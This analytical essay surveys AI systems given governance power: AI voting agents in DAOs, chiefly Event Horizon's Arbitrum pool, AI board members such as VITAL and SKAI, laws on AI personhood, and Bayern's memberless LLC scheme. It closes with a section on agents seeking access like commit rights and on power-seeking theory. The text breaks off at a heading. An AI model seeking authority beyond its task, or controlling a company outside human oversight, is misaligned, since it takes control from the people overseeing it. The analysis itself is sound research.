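Companies have begun offering agents that cast real votes. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* presents an early version of several AI delegates for ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for blockchain accounts. Each delegate has an openly stated bias, such as favouring spending on free, open-source software. When a proposal appears, the agent reads it together with the DAO's constitution and its own instructions, votes yes or no, and gives a reason. Token holders can choose a delegate whose bias they share or write instructions for a new one.

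Holders can judge an agent more easily if it states its bias than if it claims to be neutral. But the agents run on Blockful's servers, so holders have to trust the company to use the model and instructions it has published. Blockful lists verifiable models among the likely next steps. Xia and colleagues point out that current methods cannot formally verify even a fairly small language model, so that step may take a while.

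DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?* offers a similar agent to the community of IOTA, another blockchain, and says that ENS and a project called Lazy Summer already list the agent as a delegate. It votes automatically before each deadline, based on the proposal, community comments and the mood in polls. Someone could therefore try to influence its vote by posting comments from many fake accounts, without buying any tokens. Neither company says how many tokens holders have delegated to its agents, and being listed as a delegate brings no votes by itself.

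Convenience has already shifted a lot of power in DAOs, without any AI. Curve, an exchange, requires people to lock up their tokens for up to four years to get their full votes and share of the profits. Many instead give their tokens to Convex, which locks them up, passes on most of the profits and gives holders a substitute token they can sell. Convex also gets the votes, and Pahari and colleagues found that it controlled 53% of the voting power in Curve. Unlike people who delegate, these holders cannot simply take their votes back. An AI service that bundled voting with a better return could grow in the same way, even if its customers didn't care how it voted.

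NEAR, another blockchain, has plans that go further. Shreves describes a roadmap that starts with AI assistants, moves on to AI delegates and ends with an "AI CEO". The last stage, which is still a plan, would give an AI far more power than the first, because a chief executive decides which proposals to make while an assistant explains them. NEAR's new governing body, the House of Stake, began operating in late 2025. It has a steadier income than most such experiments because it receives newly created tokens equal to 0.5% of the supply each year.

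Much of the early activity has ended. Besides x23.ai, the voting platform Tally closed in March 2026, after serving more than 500 DAOs and other projects. Event Horizon lost the Arbitrum tokens its AI agents had voted with. Shreves attributes much of this to a lack of money. Summaries and voting records are most useful when everyone can read them for free, and DAOs have been reluctant to pay for them.

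### Buterin's personal voting agents

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts many of the largest DAOs, has proposed giving each person their own AI agent. In January 2026 he called voting by token holders inefficient and easy to capture, and suggested that AI could reduce the fatigue of making so many decisions, as reported in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). In February he proposed "AI stewards" that would handle routine votes and refer important questions to their owners, according to CoinDesk (2026). Agents would also bet on which proposals voters would accept, to help filter out the many poor ones that AI makes possible. Privacy technology would let an agent assess confidential material, such as job applications, without publishing it.

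This differs from having a single AI delegate for everyone. Buterin opposed handing power directly to AI systems, and Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity* reports his concern that weak systems would fill DAOs with bad decisions.

The arithmetic of turnout supports his argument. If personal agents raised turnout from 15% to 60%, an attacker facing united opposition would need more than half of all tokens, because holding all of the other 40% would no longer be enough to win.

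BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post promoting a rival voting system, objects that the agent would interpret a person's values when the person could express them directly. The rival system is only a design, but the objection is sound. Someone who has rarely voted leaves an agent little history to learn from, and if they also don't check its votes, nobody may notice its mistakes. Balietti and colleagues warn more generally in *Slaying the Dragon* that people could be left with little control if agents did most of the work in DAOs. Letting the person overrule the agent on important questions partly addresses this, but the agent has to recognise which questions are important. The proposal that captured Tornado Cash looked like a routine repeat of an earlier one.

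Personal agents may also be less independent than they look. Suppose that 60% of tokens vote, and that agents running on the same model cast three-quarters of those votes. A proposal worded to mislead that model would win 45% to 15%, and its author would need only enough tokens to submit it.

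## An AI voting pool in the Arbitrum DAO: the Event Horizon case

In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO delegated 7 million of its own ARB tokens to a voting pool run by a company called Event Horizon, to get more people to vote. By the following June AI agents were casting the pool's votes, and the DAO took back almost all the tokens. The case is unusually well documented because the company, its critics and other delegates argued about it on a public forum.

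### A pool for small holders

A person with $500 worth of ARB has little reason to spend an evening reading a proposal, because such a small vote will not change the result. Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) proposed to address this with a voting pool that anyone could join with a free pass. The pool would cast all 7 million of its tokens, worth about $3.5 million at the time, for whatever most of its voters chose. Event Horizon expected this to correct low turnout, since each vote would control more tokens when fewer people voted.

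The DAO kept ownership of the tokens and limited the delegation to one year. Any three members of a five-person oversight committee, which included someone from Event Horizon, could turn the pool's vote into an abstention. The DAO could also recall the tokens through a vote on Snapshot, an outside voting website, without a second vote on the blockchain. The proposal called a rogue vote "virtually impossible", because the pool could hardly ever pass anything without broad support from other delegates.

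Turnout was far below the target, which Shreves's review of failed governance tools gives as 2,625 participants. In its mid-term report, Event Horizon reported 10 to 15 voters per proposal over the first six months. When ten people voted, each controlled an average of 700,000 ARB, worth about $350,000, just for collecting a free pass. The extra power evidently did not attract people. Event Horizon's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool* mentions an earlier trial in which about 30 people voted on each proposal with only $40,000 of delegated tokens.

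After several dozen calls with users, Event Horizon concluded that the work of voting was putting people off. A conscientious voter had to read long forum arguments, attend calls, and often vote twice on the same proposal. The company decided to have AI agents do this for them.

### Many agents on one model

About halfway through the year, each user got an agent. The user answered a few questions, which the company said took under two minutes. The agent voted on every proposal until the user told it otherwise. In its announcement, Event Horizon compared the user to an emperor and the agent to a consul. Users could still decide a particular vote, but only by instructing the agent.

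Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* describes how the pool votes. The company's software copies each new Arbitrum proposal to a separate voting page and runs a language model once for each registered agent. The model receives the user's chosen personality and saved preferences, the full proposal, and supporting material such as the forum discussion. It chooses for, against or abstain and writes a reason. Event Horizon signs the vote with the agent's private key. Voting on the copy closes 24 hours before the real vote, and the company then casts all of the pool's votes for the winning option.

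Every agent uses the same model and documents, so only the text about the user differs. In Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a later plan for more AI tools, the company called this lack of differentiation one of the greatest limitations of voting by agents. It had found that changing the prompt only subtly changed an agent's reasoning.

Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents matching their users' wishes 95% of the time would represent people better than 10 humans voting for themselves. In the mid-term report, it made the same argument with 10,000 agents and 90% accuracy. These percentages were hypothetical, and the argument also depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose the pool has 200 users, of whom 110 oppose a proposal, and each agent has a 90% chance of voting as its user would.

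| | For | Against | How the pool votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the users want | 90 | 110 | 7 million against |
| Agents' mistakes fall on both sides | 92 | 108 | 7 million against |
| All 20 mistakes favour the proposal | 110 | 90 | 7 million for |

The agents are right 90% of the time in both of the lower rows. In the last row, something in the proposal's wording causes the model they share to make mistakes, and the pool casts 7 million votes for a proposal that most of its users opposed. If the pool divided its tokens in proportion to the agents' votes, the same mistakes would turn a margin of 700,000 against into 700,000 for. Because the pool instead casts all its votes for the winning side, the swing is ten times as large.

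The agents did not always agree. Event Horizon's public voting record lists results of 78 to 12 and 79 to 17 on two early proposals, for a peer-support scheme and a grants programme. But according to its summaries, the opponents made nearly the same complaint both times, that building a community would not raise the token's value soon enough. This could be because a few users had the same preference, or because a model tends to produce the same argument.

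Event Horizon planned to ask users afterwards whether their agents had voted as they wished. It would also treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction, but users who had forgotten about their agents would leave them running too.

### The fake accounts

Around the time of the switch, someone used fake accounts in one of the pool's votes. About 30 accounts voted, up from the usual 10 to 15, so half or more may have been fake. Event Horizon suspected that one of the DAO's delegates was trolling. It blamed the breach on having required only a low score from Gitcoin Passport, a service that rates the evidence that an account belongs to a real person.

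The company responded by moving all voting to the agents, which it could block. It began tracking users' IP addresses, blocking VPNs and watching for many agents created from one place. It also planned to look for similarities among users' conversations with their agents, since one person controlling several agents might give them similar instructions. If a group of agents looked suspicious, the company would freeze them and publish its reasons. The people who could veto the pool's votes would have 22 hours to do so after each pool vote closed, and would get a warning about late surges and narrow results.

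These measures gave Event Horizon more control over the pool. The company could read every user's instructions and decide which agents counted. It acknowledged the "trade-off of greater centralization" but considered it justified, because access to the pool was free and users had no right to it.

It also argued that the pool would become harder to capture as more honest users created agents. This is partly true. Seven fake accounts could have reversed an earlier vote with eight voters, one of them opposed, while reversing the 79 to 17 vote would have taken 63. But at two minutes per agent, someone could set up 63 in just over two hours if the address checks and other controls failed to stop them, and a close vote would require far fewer.

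Event Horizon then offered to have the pool abstain whenever it was likely to decide a contentious vote. The company said that this, together with the veto, left "effectively zero risk" to the DAO. It overlooked that Arbitrum counts abstentions towards the quorum. If a proposal needs 190 million votes and has 185 million in favour, 7 million abstentions are enough to make it valid. The company would also have to judge which votes were contentious.

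### L2BEAT's challenge

In May 2025 L2BEAT, a delegate that had supported the original delegation, asked the DAO to reconsider it. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* noted that the pool was now the 19th largest delegate and got almost all of its voting power from the DAO's own tokens. L2BEAT thought that voting by agents was worth trying. It objected that the DAO had approved an experiment with human voters, which had not worked, and had never approved the experiment with agents that replaced it.

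Delegates had a week to discuss the proposal and another to vote. Option A would accept the change and leave the pool with all 7 million ARB. Option B would accept it but reduce the delegation to 100,000 ARB, keeping the pool a meaningful delegate without letting it swing a vote. Option C would end the initiative and return every token to the treasury.

Event Horizon argued in its mid-term report that its mission was still to increase the number of voters. The original proposal partly supports this, because it promised to report on "voters" without specifying that they had to be human. But it also described a pool guided by hundreds of individual pass holders and promised to bring in thousands more minds, so a reader in 2024 would have had no reason to expect AI agents.

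The lack of a mandate was the most common objection. In the forum thread on the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power*, some delegates chose option C because they thought a new plan needed a new proposal, and one warned that the exception could become the norm. SEEDGov, another delegate, pointed out that the process now mentioned 187 active agents, although only 18 people had voted in December, and asked who controlled the agents. Entropy, which had followed the project closely, reported low participation and weak protection against fake accounts.

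Nobody in these exchanges cited a harmful proposal the agents had passed or a good one they had blocked. This is limited reassurance, because the agents had been voting for only a few months and the DAO had set few standards for judging them. One delegate wrote later in the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power* thread that the DAO had never agreed on clear objectives, which made it hard to tell whether the project had succeeded.

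Some delegates who liked the experiment voted for option A because they thought 100,000 ARB was too little. They wanted an intermediate choice, such as 500,000 or a million. FranklinDAO instead suggested sharing the tokens among delegates who had taken part in more than about 75% of votes over six months, with at most 500,000 for each. It voted for option C in the meantime.

Event Horizon publicly supported L2BEAT's proposal, and its agents voted on it. Of 218 votes in the pool, 189 were for the reduction to 100,000 ARB, 25 for keeping the full amount, 3 for ending the delegation and 1 to abstain. Under its usual procedure, the pool would then have voted all 7 million of its tokens for the reduction, a cut of 98.6%.

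The agents' vote for the cut is weak evidence that they had no interest in keeping power. Their instructions were to represent users, and they could read a forum where the company and most delegates already favoured the cut. The agents might have voted differently if Event Horizon had campaigned to keep the tokens.

The DAO approved the cut in early June, with more than 3% of the eligible tokens used to vote. The MSS, a group of signers that held the delegated tokens for the DAO, then began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

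### Relying on agents to reach quorum

The most practical argument for leaving the pool alone was that the DAO needed its votes. Proposals to change Arbitrum's constitution required a quorum of 5% of eligible tokens, about 215 million ARB, and often had difficulty reaching it. When L2BEAT made its proposal, the DAO was also considering lowering the quorum to 4.5%, or about 190 million. A delegate called JoJo pointed out that removing 7 million active votes would offset more than a quarter of that 25 million reduction. JoJo disliked the move to AI but initially favoured option A so that the tokens would stay in use.

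Entropy supported a smaller delegation but abstained because it would have preferred to wait a week to avoid interfering with the quorum vote. Other delegates wanted to treat the quorum as a separate problem. Areta voted to leave the pool with 100,000 ARB and gave the quorum as a reason for not cutting it to zero. But 100,000 votes would have made almost no difference to the quorum, since they were only about 0.05% of what a constitutional proposal needed.

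Event Horizon had already presented its pool as a neutral way to help reach quorum. Agents suit this role because they vote every time, but a DAO that cannot pass anything without an agent's votes may keep the agent even if members dislike how it votes or how its operator runs it. A quorum is also meant to show that enough holders cared to take part, and agents' votes weaken that purpose. Here the DAO would have been meeting its own threshold with treasury tokens that a company's software voted automatically.

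The pool voted 199 to 20 for the lower quorum, according to Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] AIP*, a page on a site that lists DAO votes. The change seems to have gone through despite the loss of the pool's tokens. By October 2025 the constitutional quorum was growing 1.5 times as fast as the 3% quorum for ordinary proposals, as a 4.5% quorum would.

The underlying problem remained: the constitutional quorum kept rising with the number of eligible tokens, while the number delegated to active voters stayed about the same. Another proposal listed by Goverland put the quorum's growth at 54 million ARB a year. At that rate, the pool's original 7 million votes would have offset less than seven weeks of growth. The October proposal instead tied the quorum to the amount of delegated voting power, which addresses the cause without needing any agent to vote.

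### Voting continued after the cut

According to Shreves, the one-year delegation expired around September 2025 and the DAO did not renew it. Shreves treats this as the end of the initiative but does not mention that the June vote had already removed nearly all of the tokens. The agents also kept voting on the pool's copies of Arbitrum proposals. The table uses results from Event Horizon and Goverland.

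| Subject of the pool's vote | When | Votes | Share for the leading option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants programme | Soon after the switch to agents | 96 | 82% |
| Cutting the pool's own power | June 2025 | 218 | 87% |
| Lowering the quorum | July 2025 | 219 | 91% |
| New quorum formula | October 2025 | 378 | 67% |
| Pay for council members | October 2025 | 384 | 60% |
| Keeping a council member | November 2025 | 374 | 95% |
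| Electing other council members | December 2025 | 385 | 39% |

Shreves gives 80 to 90 agent votes per proposal after the switch, which fits the earliest results but not the later ones. The number of votes kept rising after the pool had lost almost all of its power, and in the last four rows it hardly varied by subject. Human turnout would probably have fallen once there was so little left to decide. These totals are therefore a better measure of how many agents were registered than of how many people were interested.

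The agents split 229 to 123 in the vote on pay, with 32 abstentions, according to Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV Council Compensation*. Agents running on the same model can evidently disagree, at least when their users' stated preferences differ. The DAO can't see that disagreement when the pool is winner-take-all, because the 123 opposing votes are added to the majority's total. In the council election, recorded in Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV*, the leading candidate received 152 of 385 votes. Arbitrum allowed voters to divide their votes among the candidates in that election, but if the pool followed its usual winner-take-all rule, fewer than 40% of the agents decided its entire vote.

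The pool's vote on the election closed on 3 December 2025, so the agents were still voting almost three months after the delegation was due to end. It is unclear how many ARB, if any, these votes carried, or whether the pool has voted in Arbitrum since. Event Horizon's software copies proposals and collects agents' votes whether or not the pool has enough tokens to affect the outcome.

The company's follow-up plan included splitting the pool's votes in proportion to its users' preferences, which would reduce the effect of shared mistakes like those in the worked example but would not prevent them. The company also proposed training models to vote in the style of leading delegates. Some delegates were more worried about one company supplying all the agents. A representative of x23.ai, a competing company, wanted the DAO to give voting power to several providers and compare them. x23.ai stood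 to gain from this, but delegates with no obvious stake also preferred several agents, each with less power. Event Horizon replied that it did not want to run a competition for other companies.

### Who held the power

The DAO gave the 7 million votes to a pool for human voters, and Event Horizon later replaced the humans with agents. No agent sought the votes. Users could instruct their own agents, but the company chose the model, held the keys, wrote the software that counted the votes and could freeze any agent it distrusted. The company therefore held most of the power that people attributed to the agents, subject to a veto by others.

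Event Horizon openly announced the agents on the forum, explained how they worked and asked for comments. But it started using them before it had the DAO's approval, which it obtained only after L2BEAT pressed the issue. In the meantime, agents directed 7 million votes. The original terms limited who could hold the tokens and for how long, but did not require Event Horizon to ask before changing who or what decided how to use them.

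The DAO could still correct this easily because it owned the tokens. One Snapshot vote was enough to recall them, and the company did not resist. Members of Build Finance could not do the same because the attacker owned the tokens there. But the recall depended on a delegate taking the trouble to propose it, and one voter who chose option C complained that holding Event Horizon to its mandate should not have been left to L2BEAT.

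## Board seats and companies: appointment and what the law allows

Event Horizon's agents voted because a company had put them in charge of tokens that a DAO delegated to the company's pool. Similarly, an AI system gets onto a company's board when the owners or existing directors put it there. Company law adds an obstacle that most forums and DAOs don't have, because it usually specifies who can be a director, and a program rarely qualifies.

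### Three AI systems on boards

On 13 May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. The announcement, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), describes a machine learning program that analysed the financing of life science companies to predict which investments would succeed. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would be the sixth member and would vote on investments.

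VITAL's power came mostly from an agreement among the human directors, rather than from its vote. According to AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*, which reports a talk by the scientist Alan Finkel, they agreed not to invest without VITAL's approval. VITAL could therefore block a deal that all five directors wanted, but it could not make them invest. The directors could presumably have dropped the agreement, since they had made it themselves. The firm also appointed VITAL partly for publicity. One of its staff told Business Insider that the firm wanted to draw attention to developing VITAL as an independent decision maker.

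International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment group in Abu Dhabi, gave its AI a lesser position. IHC (2024) announced on 26 February 2024 that a system named Aiden Insight would observe its board. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence Board Observer appointed by International Holding board of directors* describes the position as non-voting. At its first meeting, on 6 May 2024, Aiden analysed decades of business data, financial reports and market trends. The directors could ignore it without having to overrule it. IHC credits Aiden with helping the board make well-informed decisions, but the company is praising its own project.

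SKAI, which sits on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has the clearest formal vote of any AI. The fund holds some of the country's largest companies and the prime minister chairs its board, so SKAI serves only as a comparison here. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members and gives its joining date as 26 September 2025. SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting.

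SKAI has one of the board's eight votes, so it seldom changes a result. If everyone votes and a tie defeats a proposal, SKAI decides the outcome only when four of the seven humans are in favour and three are against. The government, as sole shareholder, can also remove any director. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a Kazakh railway company's 2026 draft listing document, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". Zhenis Kassymbek has since become head of the fund (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*), and it is unclear whether the pilot will continue under him.

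The owners or directors appointed these systems because they wanted an AI involved. None of the systems earned its position through a record of work among people who could have refused it.

### Advice that directors usually follow

Most boards that use AI have not given it a seat. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100 index of London's largest listed companies to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its directors and executives reportedly use it to plan agendas and prepare for meetings. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes. Some have reportedly used it to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors, knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but calls this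 "very uncommon".

An adviser without a vote can have more influence than a director with one. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations to a board in a year, and the directors already agree with 90 of them. If they give way on eight of the other ten, the AI has changed eight decisions. SKAI's vote could change a decision only if the humans split four to three. The minutes would record 98 decisions that matched the AI's advice, but would not show which eight it had changed unless somebody wrote down the directors' views beforehand.

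A formal seat at least makes an AI's role visible. The company has to announce or record the appointment, a regulator can object to it, and shareholders can end it. When directors only follow an AI's advice, they remain responsible for the decision and can ignore the AI next time, but there is no appointment for anyone to challenge. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a person or company whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow counts as a "shadow director" and owes some of a director's duties. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be a shadow director, however often a board follows its instructions.

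Directors seem aware of the issue. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, and 49% of the directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, told Birchall that AI might eventually interrupt meetings to disagree, but that giving it a legal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

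### Why a director usually has to be human

Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from legal persons, which include companies. Both can own property, make contracts and go to court. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs a large share of big US companies, requires every director to be a natural person. Other jurisdictions are less strict. The UK, for example, requires only one human director and lets other companies fill the remaining seats. A program is neither kind of person, so it cannot be a director in its own right in either place.

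Such rules exist partly because a director has to answer for what the board does. As McEnteggart put it, a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law", and nobody can vouch that it is fit to serve.

The owner of Samruk-Kazyna, a Kazakh fund, appointed an AI called SKAI to the fund's board, but Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, according to Birchall. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), an analysis from a Kazakh law firm, explains that Article 54(1) of the country's law on joint stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund replied to a shareholders' association that a separate law on the fund lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov objects that this rule determines who chooses the directors, not who is eligible, and that the fund's reading might also allow companies to be elected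 as directors, which Kazakh law does not otherwise permit.

A second difficulty is that directors in Kazakhstan may not delegate their work, but people have to upload SKAI's documents, configure its participation and perhaps sign its ballot when the board votes by post. A court could see this as delegation. If the board broke the rules in making a decision, a director who voted against it or a shareholder whose interests it harmed can challenge it in court. SKAI's participation could expose a decision to such a challenge even if its vote did not change the result. Ospanov therefore recommends that investors ask for a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision because SKAI took part.

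### Bayern's company without members

The natural-person rule applies to directors of corporations. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, looked at a more flexible kind of business, the limited liability company or LLC. Its owners are its members, and they can set most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that a founder could leave software in control of an LLC with no human members. The steps are as follows:

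1. The founder sets up an LLC and writes an operating agreement that puts a program in charge. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, explains that an agreement can give legal effect to the state of an algorithm. It could provide, for instance, that the company will buy whatever the program orders.
2. The agreement waives a rule that would otherwise end the company. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The statute also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list.
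3. The founder withdraws, and the LLC continues without members.
4. The program runs the business. It can take payments in bitcoin without a bank account, and the LLC can own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer because it is a legal person.

Bayern's example is a network of vending machines that pays people to install and restock the machines. The software is not a legal person, but it controls an LLC that is. Only one state would need to allow this arrangement, because US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. In countries where companies can be directors, such an LLC might take a board seat that the software could not hold itself.

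The second step is the weakest. Bayern accepted that leaving the 90-day rule off the list might have been an oversight, and a legislature could correct it with one line. A later version avoids the rule by having the founder set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company's only member is then the other company. At least one critic who thinks a memberless LLC would not work accepts that software could control a company this way.

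In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2021) also accepts that Bayern's technique works but objects to its consequences, arguing that such companies would suit criminals particularly well and that governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they register.

Others expect judges to find some way to stop the scheme. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) lists their reasons: the result is too far from legal experience, courts will fear robots taking over, or the law exists to promote human rights. Bayern rejects these objections, but they are predictions about what judges will do, and no court is known to have ruled on a company of this kind.

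Another objection is that some human will keep the formal power to change the operating agreement. In a reply on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) answered that this makes little difference, especially if a contract forbids that person from using the power. He compared a memberless LLC with one whose thousands of members can act only unanimously and so have no power in practice. The comparison is fair where humans cannot act, but one person who is free to rewrite the agreement can quickly take back control of the company, which matters a lot to its customers and creditors.

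In practice, whoever controls the server can alter the program, whatever the operating agreement provides. Founders also remain liable for their own negligence, so Bayern thought a selfish developer would have little reason to use an LLC. In 2014 he doubted that software would know what to do if someone sued it. An agent can now read a legal complaint and write to a law firm, so that obstacle has largely gone.

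### Wyoming's rules for DAO companies

Wyoming seemed to come closest of any state to inviting companies run by software. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021) let a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) register as an LLC, which gives it its own legal personality. The act also let a DAO choose to be "algorithmically managed" rather than managed by its members, although it needed at least one member to form.

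The legislature dropped that choice a year later. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022), every DAO must state how its members will manage it and how much of the management will be algorithmic. Management belongs either to the members alone or to the members together with smart contracts, which are programs that automatically carry out the terms of an agreement. These programs can hold and transfer assets and administer votes, and the DAO must be able to update them.

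Wyoming's dissolution rules are a more direct obstacle to Bayern's plan. Under *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114* (2021), as amended, a DAO must dissolve if all its members withdraw or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party can ask a court to order dissolution.

An agent could still do nearly all the work. The provision on dissolution does not specify how much control a human must have, so a founder who can replace the software but never looks at it might be enough. Another provision dissolves a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, but an agent that made routine payments could probably prevent that. It would also be difficult to prove from blockchain records that no human is in control. The *2022 Wyoming Statutes* (2022) also let a DAO's founding documents eliminate the fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully that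 managers normally owe, so the one human in control might owe the other members very little.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several states have ruled out making AI systems legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022, including four that have become law. The table lists those four and some of the proposals. Its other sources are The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) and, for Oklahoma, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

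| State | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No personhood for AI, animals, objects or the environment |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | No personhood for AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | No personhood for AI; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Signed in April 2026 | No personhood for AI |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate | No personhood for AI |
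| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | No personhood or company office for AI |
| Missouri | Proposed in 2026 | No personhood or company office for AI |
| Wisconsin | Proposed in 2026, not enacted | No personhood or company office for AI |
| South Carolina, Washington | Pending in June 2026 | No personhood for AI or various other nonhuman things |

The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto their AI. By contrast, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two researchers whose work AI Frontiers describes, argue that letting an advanced AI own property and make contracts would give it something to lose, so the law could hold it accountable. AI Frontiers also acknowledges that these rights could help an AI accumulate wealth and power. The four enacted laws had little immediate effect because AI systems already lacked legal personality. They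 mainly prevent judges from recognising it later.

These laws also barely affect Bayern's argument. In his scheme the legal person is the company, and AI Frontiers notes that the laws do not address whether people have to run it. The Ohio and Missouri bills would go further. The Ohio Legislature's text would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* has a similar rule. Either bill would rule out a seat like SKAI's, but neither would clearly stop human directors from agreeing among themselves to invest only with a program's approval, as the directors who worked with VITAL did.

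## Whether agents seek authority themselves

People gave VITAL and SKAI board seats and gave Event Horizon's agents votes. In a few other cases, an agent has pushed for access or influence without any obvious instruction to do so, and the reason is much harder to establish.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose an agent that fixes bugs for a software project asks for commit access. There are at least four possible reasons:

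- The operator ordered it to ask.
- The operator's instructions were loose enough to allow it. "Help the project however you can" doesn't mention commit access, but doesn't rule it out either.
- Access was useful for the agent's task. Its patches were waiting for review, and access would end the wait. Researchers call this instrumental power-seeking.
- The agent valued access for itself. In terms of behaviour, this means that it would seek access even where access did nothing for its task.

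An agent's request for authority can reflect both a practical reason and the freedom its creator gave it. Bob asked for merge rights so it could clear its review queue, but its creator had also given it a lot of freedom.

An agent's instructions and message logs are more useful than a public record for telling apart the possible explanations for its behaviour. Rerunning the agent is better still, because someone with the same model and files can run it many times, change one thing, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

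| Explanation | Evidence in the files and logs | Result of a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered it | A message telling the agent to get access | Without the message, the agent doesn't ask |
| Loose instructions allowed it | A broad brief and no such message | With a narrower brief, the agent doesn't ask |
| Access was useful for the task | Reasoning that connects access to the task | If patches no longer have to wait, the agent doesn't ask |
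| The agent valued access for itself | Similar requests during unrelated tasks | The agent asks even when access is useless or gets in the way |

Usually only the operator has the files, and operators may have reasons to keep them private. The agent's own account is weaker evidence than the files, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did. The account may also leave out the operator's role, as TomWikiAssist's may have done.

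### Why many goals favour keeping options open

The argument that AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals predates today's agents. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument as a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measured the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

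A small decision tree shows how the argument works. A project offers an agent a maintainer's role, and the agent can decline or accept:

- Decline
  - A: the project stays as it is
- Accept, then choose one of three directions
  - B: the project adds features faster
  - C: the project becomes more secure
  - D: the project becomes simpler

Suppose a goal assigns each of the four outcomes a random score between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest score. Three of the four require accepting the maintainer role, so accepting is the best choice for 75% of goals. An agent that declines scores 0.5 on average, while one that accepts and picks the best of the three directions averages 0.75. These goals assign no value to being a maintainer, so the role is attractive only because it leads to more outcomes.

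The theorem doesn't need random scores. If a goal gives the outcomes any four different scores, there are 24 ways to arrange those scores, and 18 of them put the highest score on B, C or D. Turner and colleagues proved that a broad class of decision problems has the same kind of symmetry, so that for most goals the best policy keeps more options open.

A role usually costs something to obtain, however, and the cost changes the result. If accepting takes c off the agent's score, the share of goals that still favour it is

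(1 − c) − (1 − c⁴)/4.

This is 75% when the role takes no effort to get (c = 0), 65% when c is 0.1 and 50% when c is 0.25. Two years of editing before an election for Wikipedia administrator could easily be more work than the role is worth to an agent with some other task.

The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which always make the best possible choice for their goal. Trained models are not optimal, and training may give them habits that don't amount to pursuing any single goal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to several non-optimal ways of making decisions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), but experiments are still needed to show whether a particular model makes decisions in one of those ways.

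Operators also don't choose goals at random. An agent with the task "fix this bug and stop" has no use for outcomes B, C and D, and an operator can tell an agent not to take on roles that nobody assigned to it. The mathematics is a good reason to test for power-seeking, but it can't be used to predict how often a given model will seek power.

### Testing for power-seeking on a server

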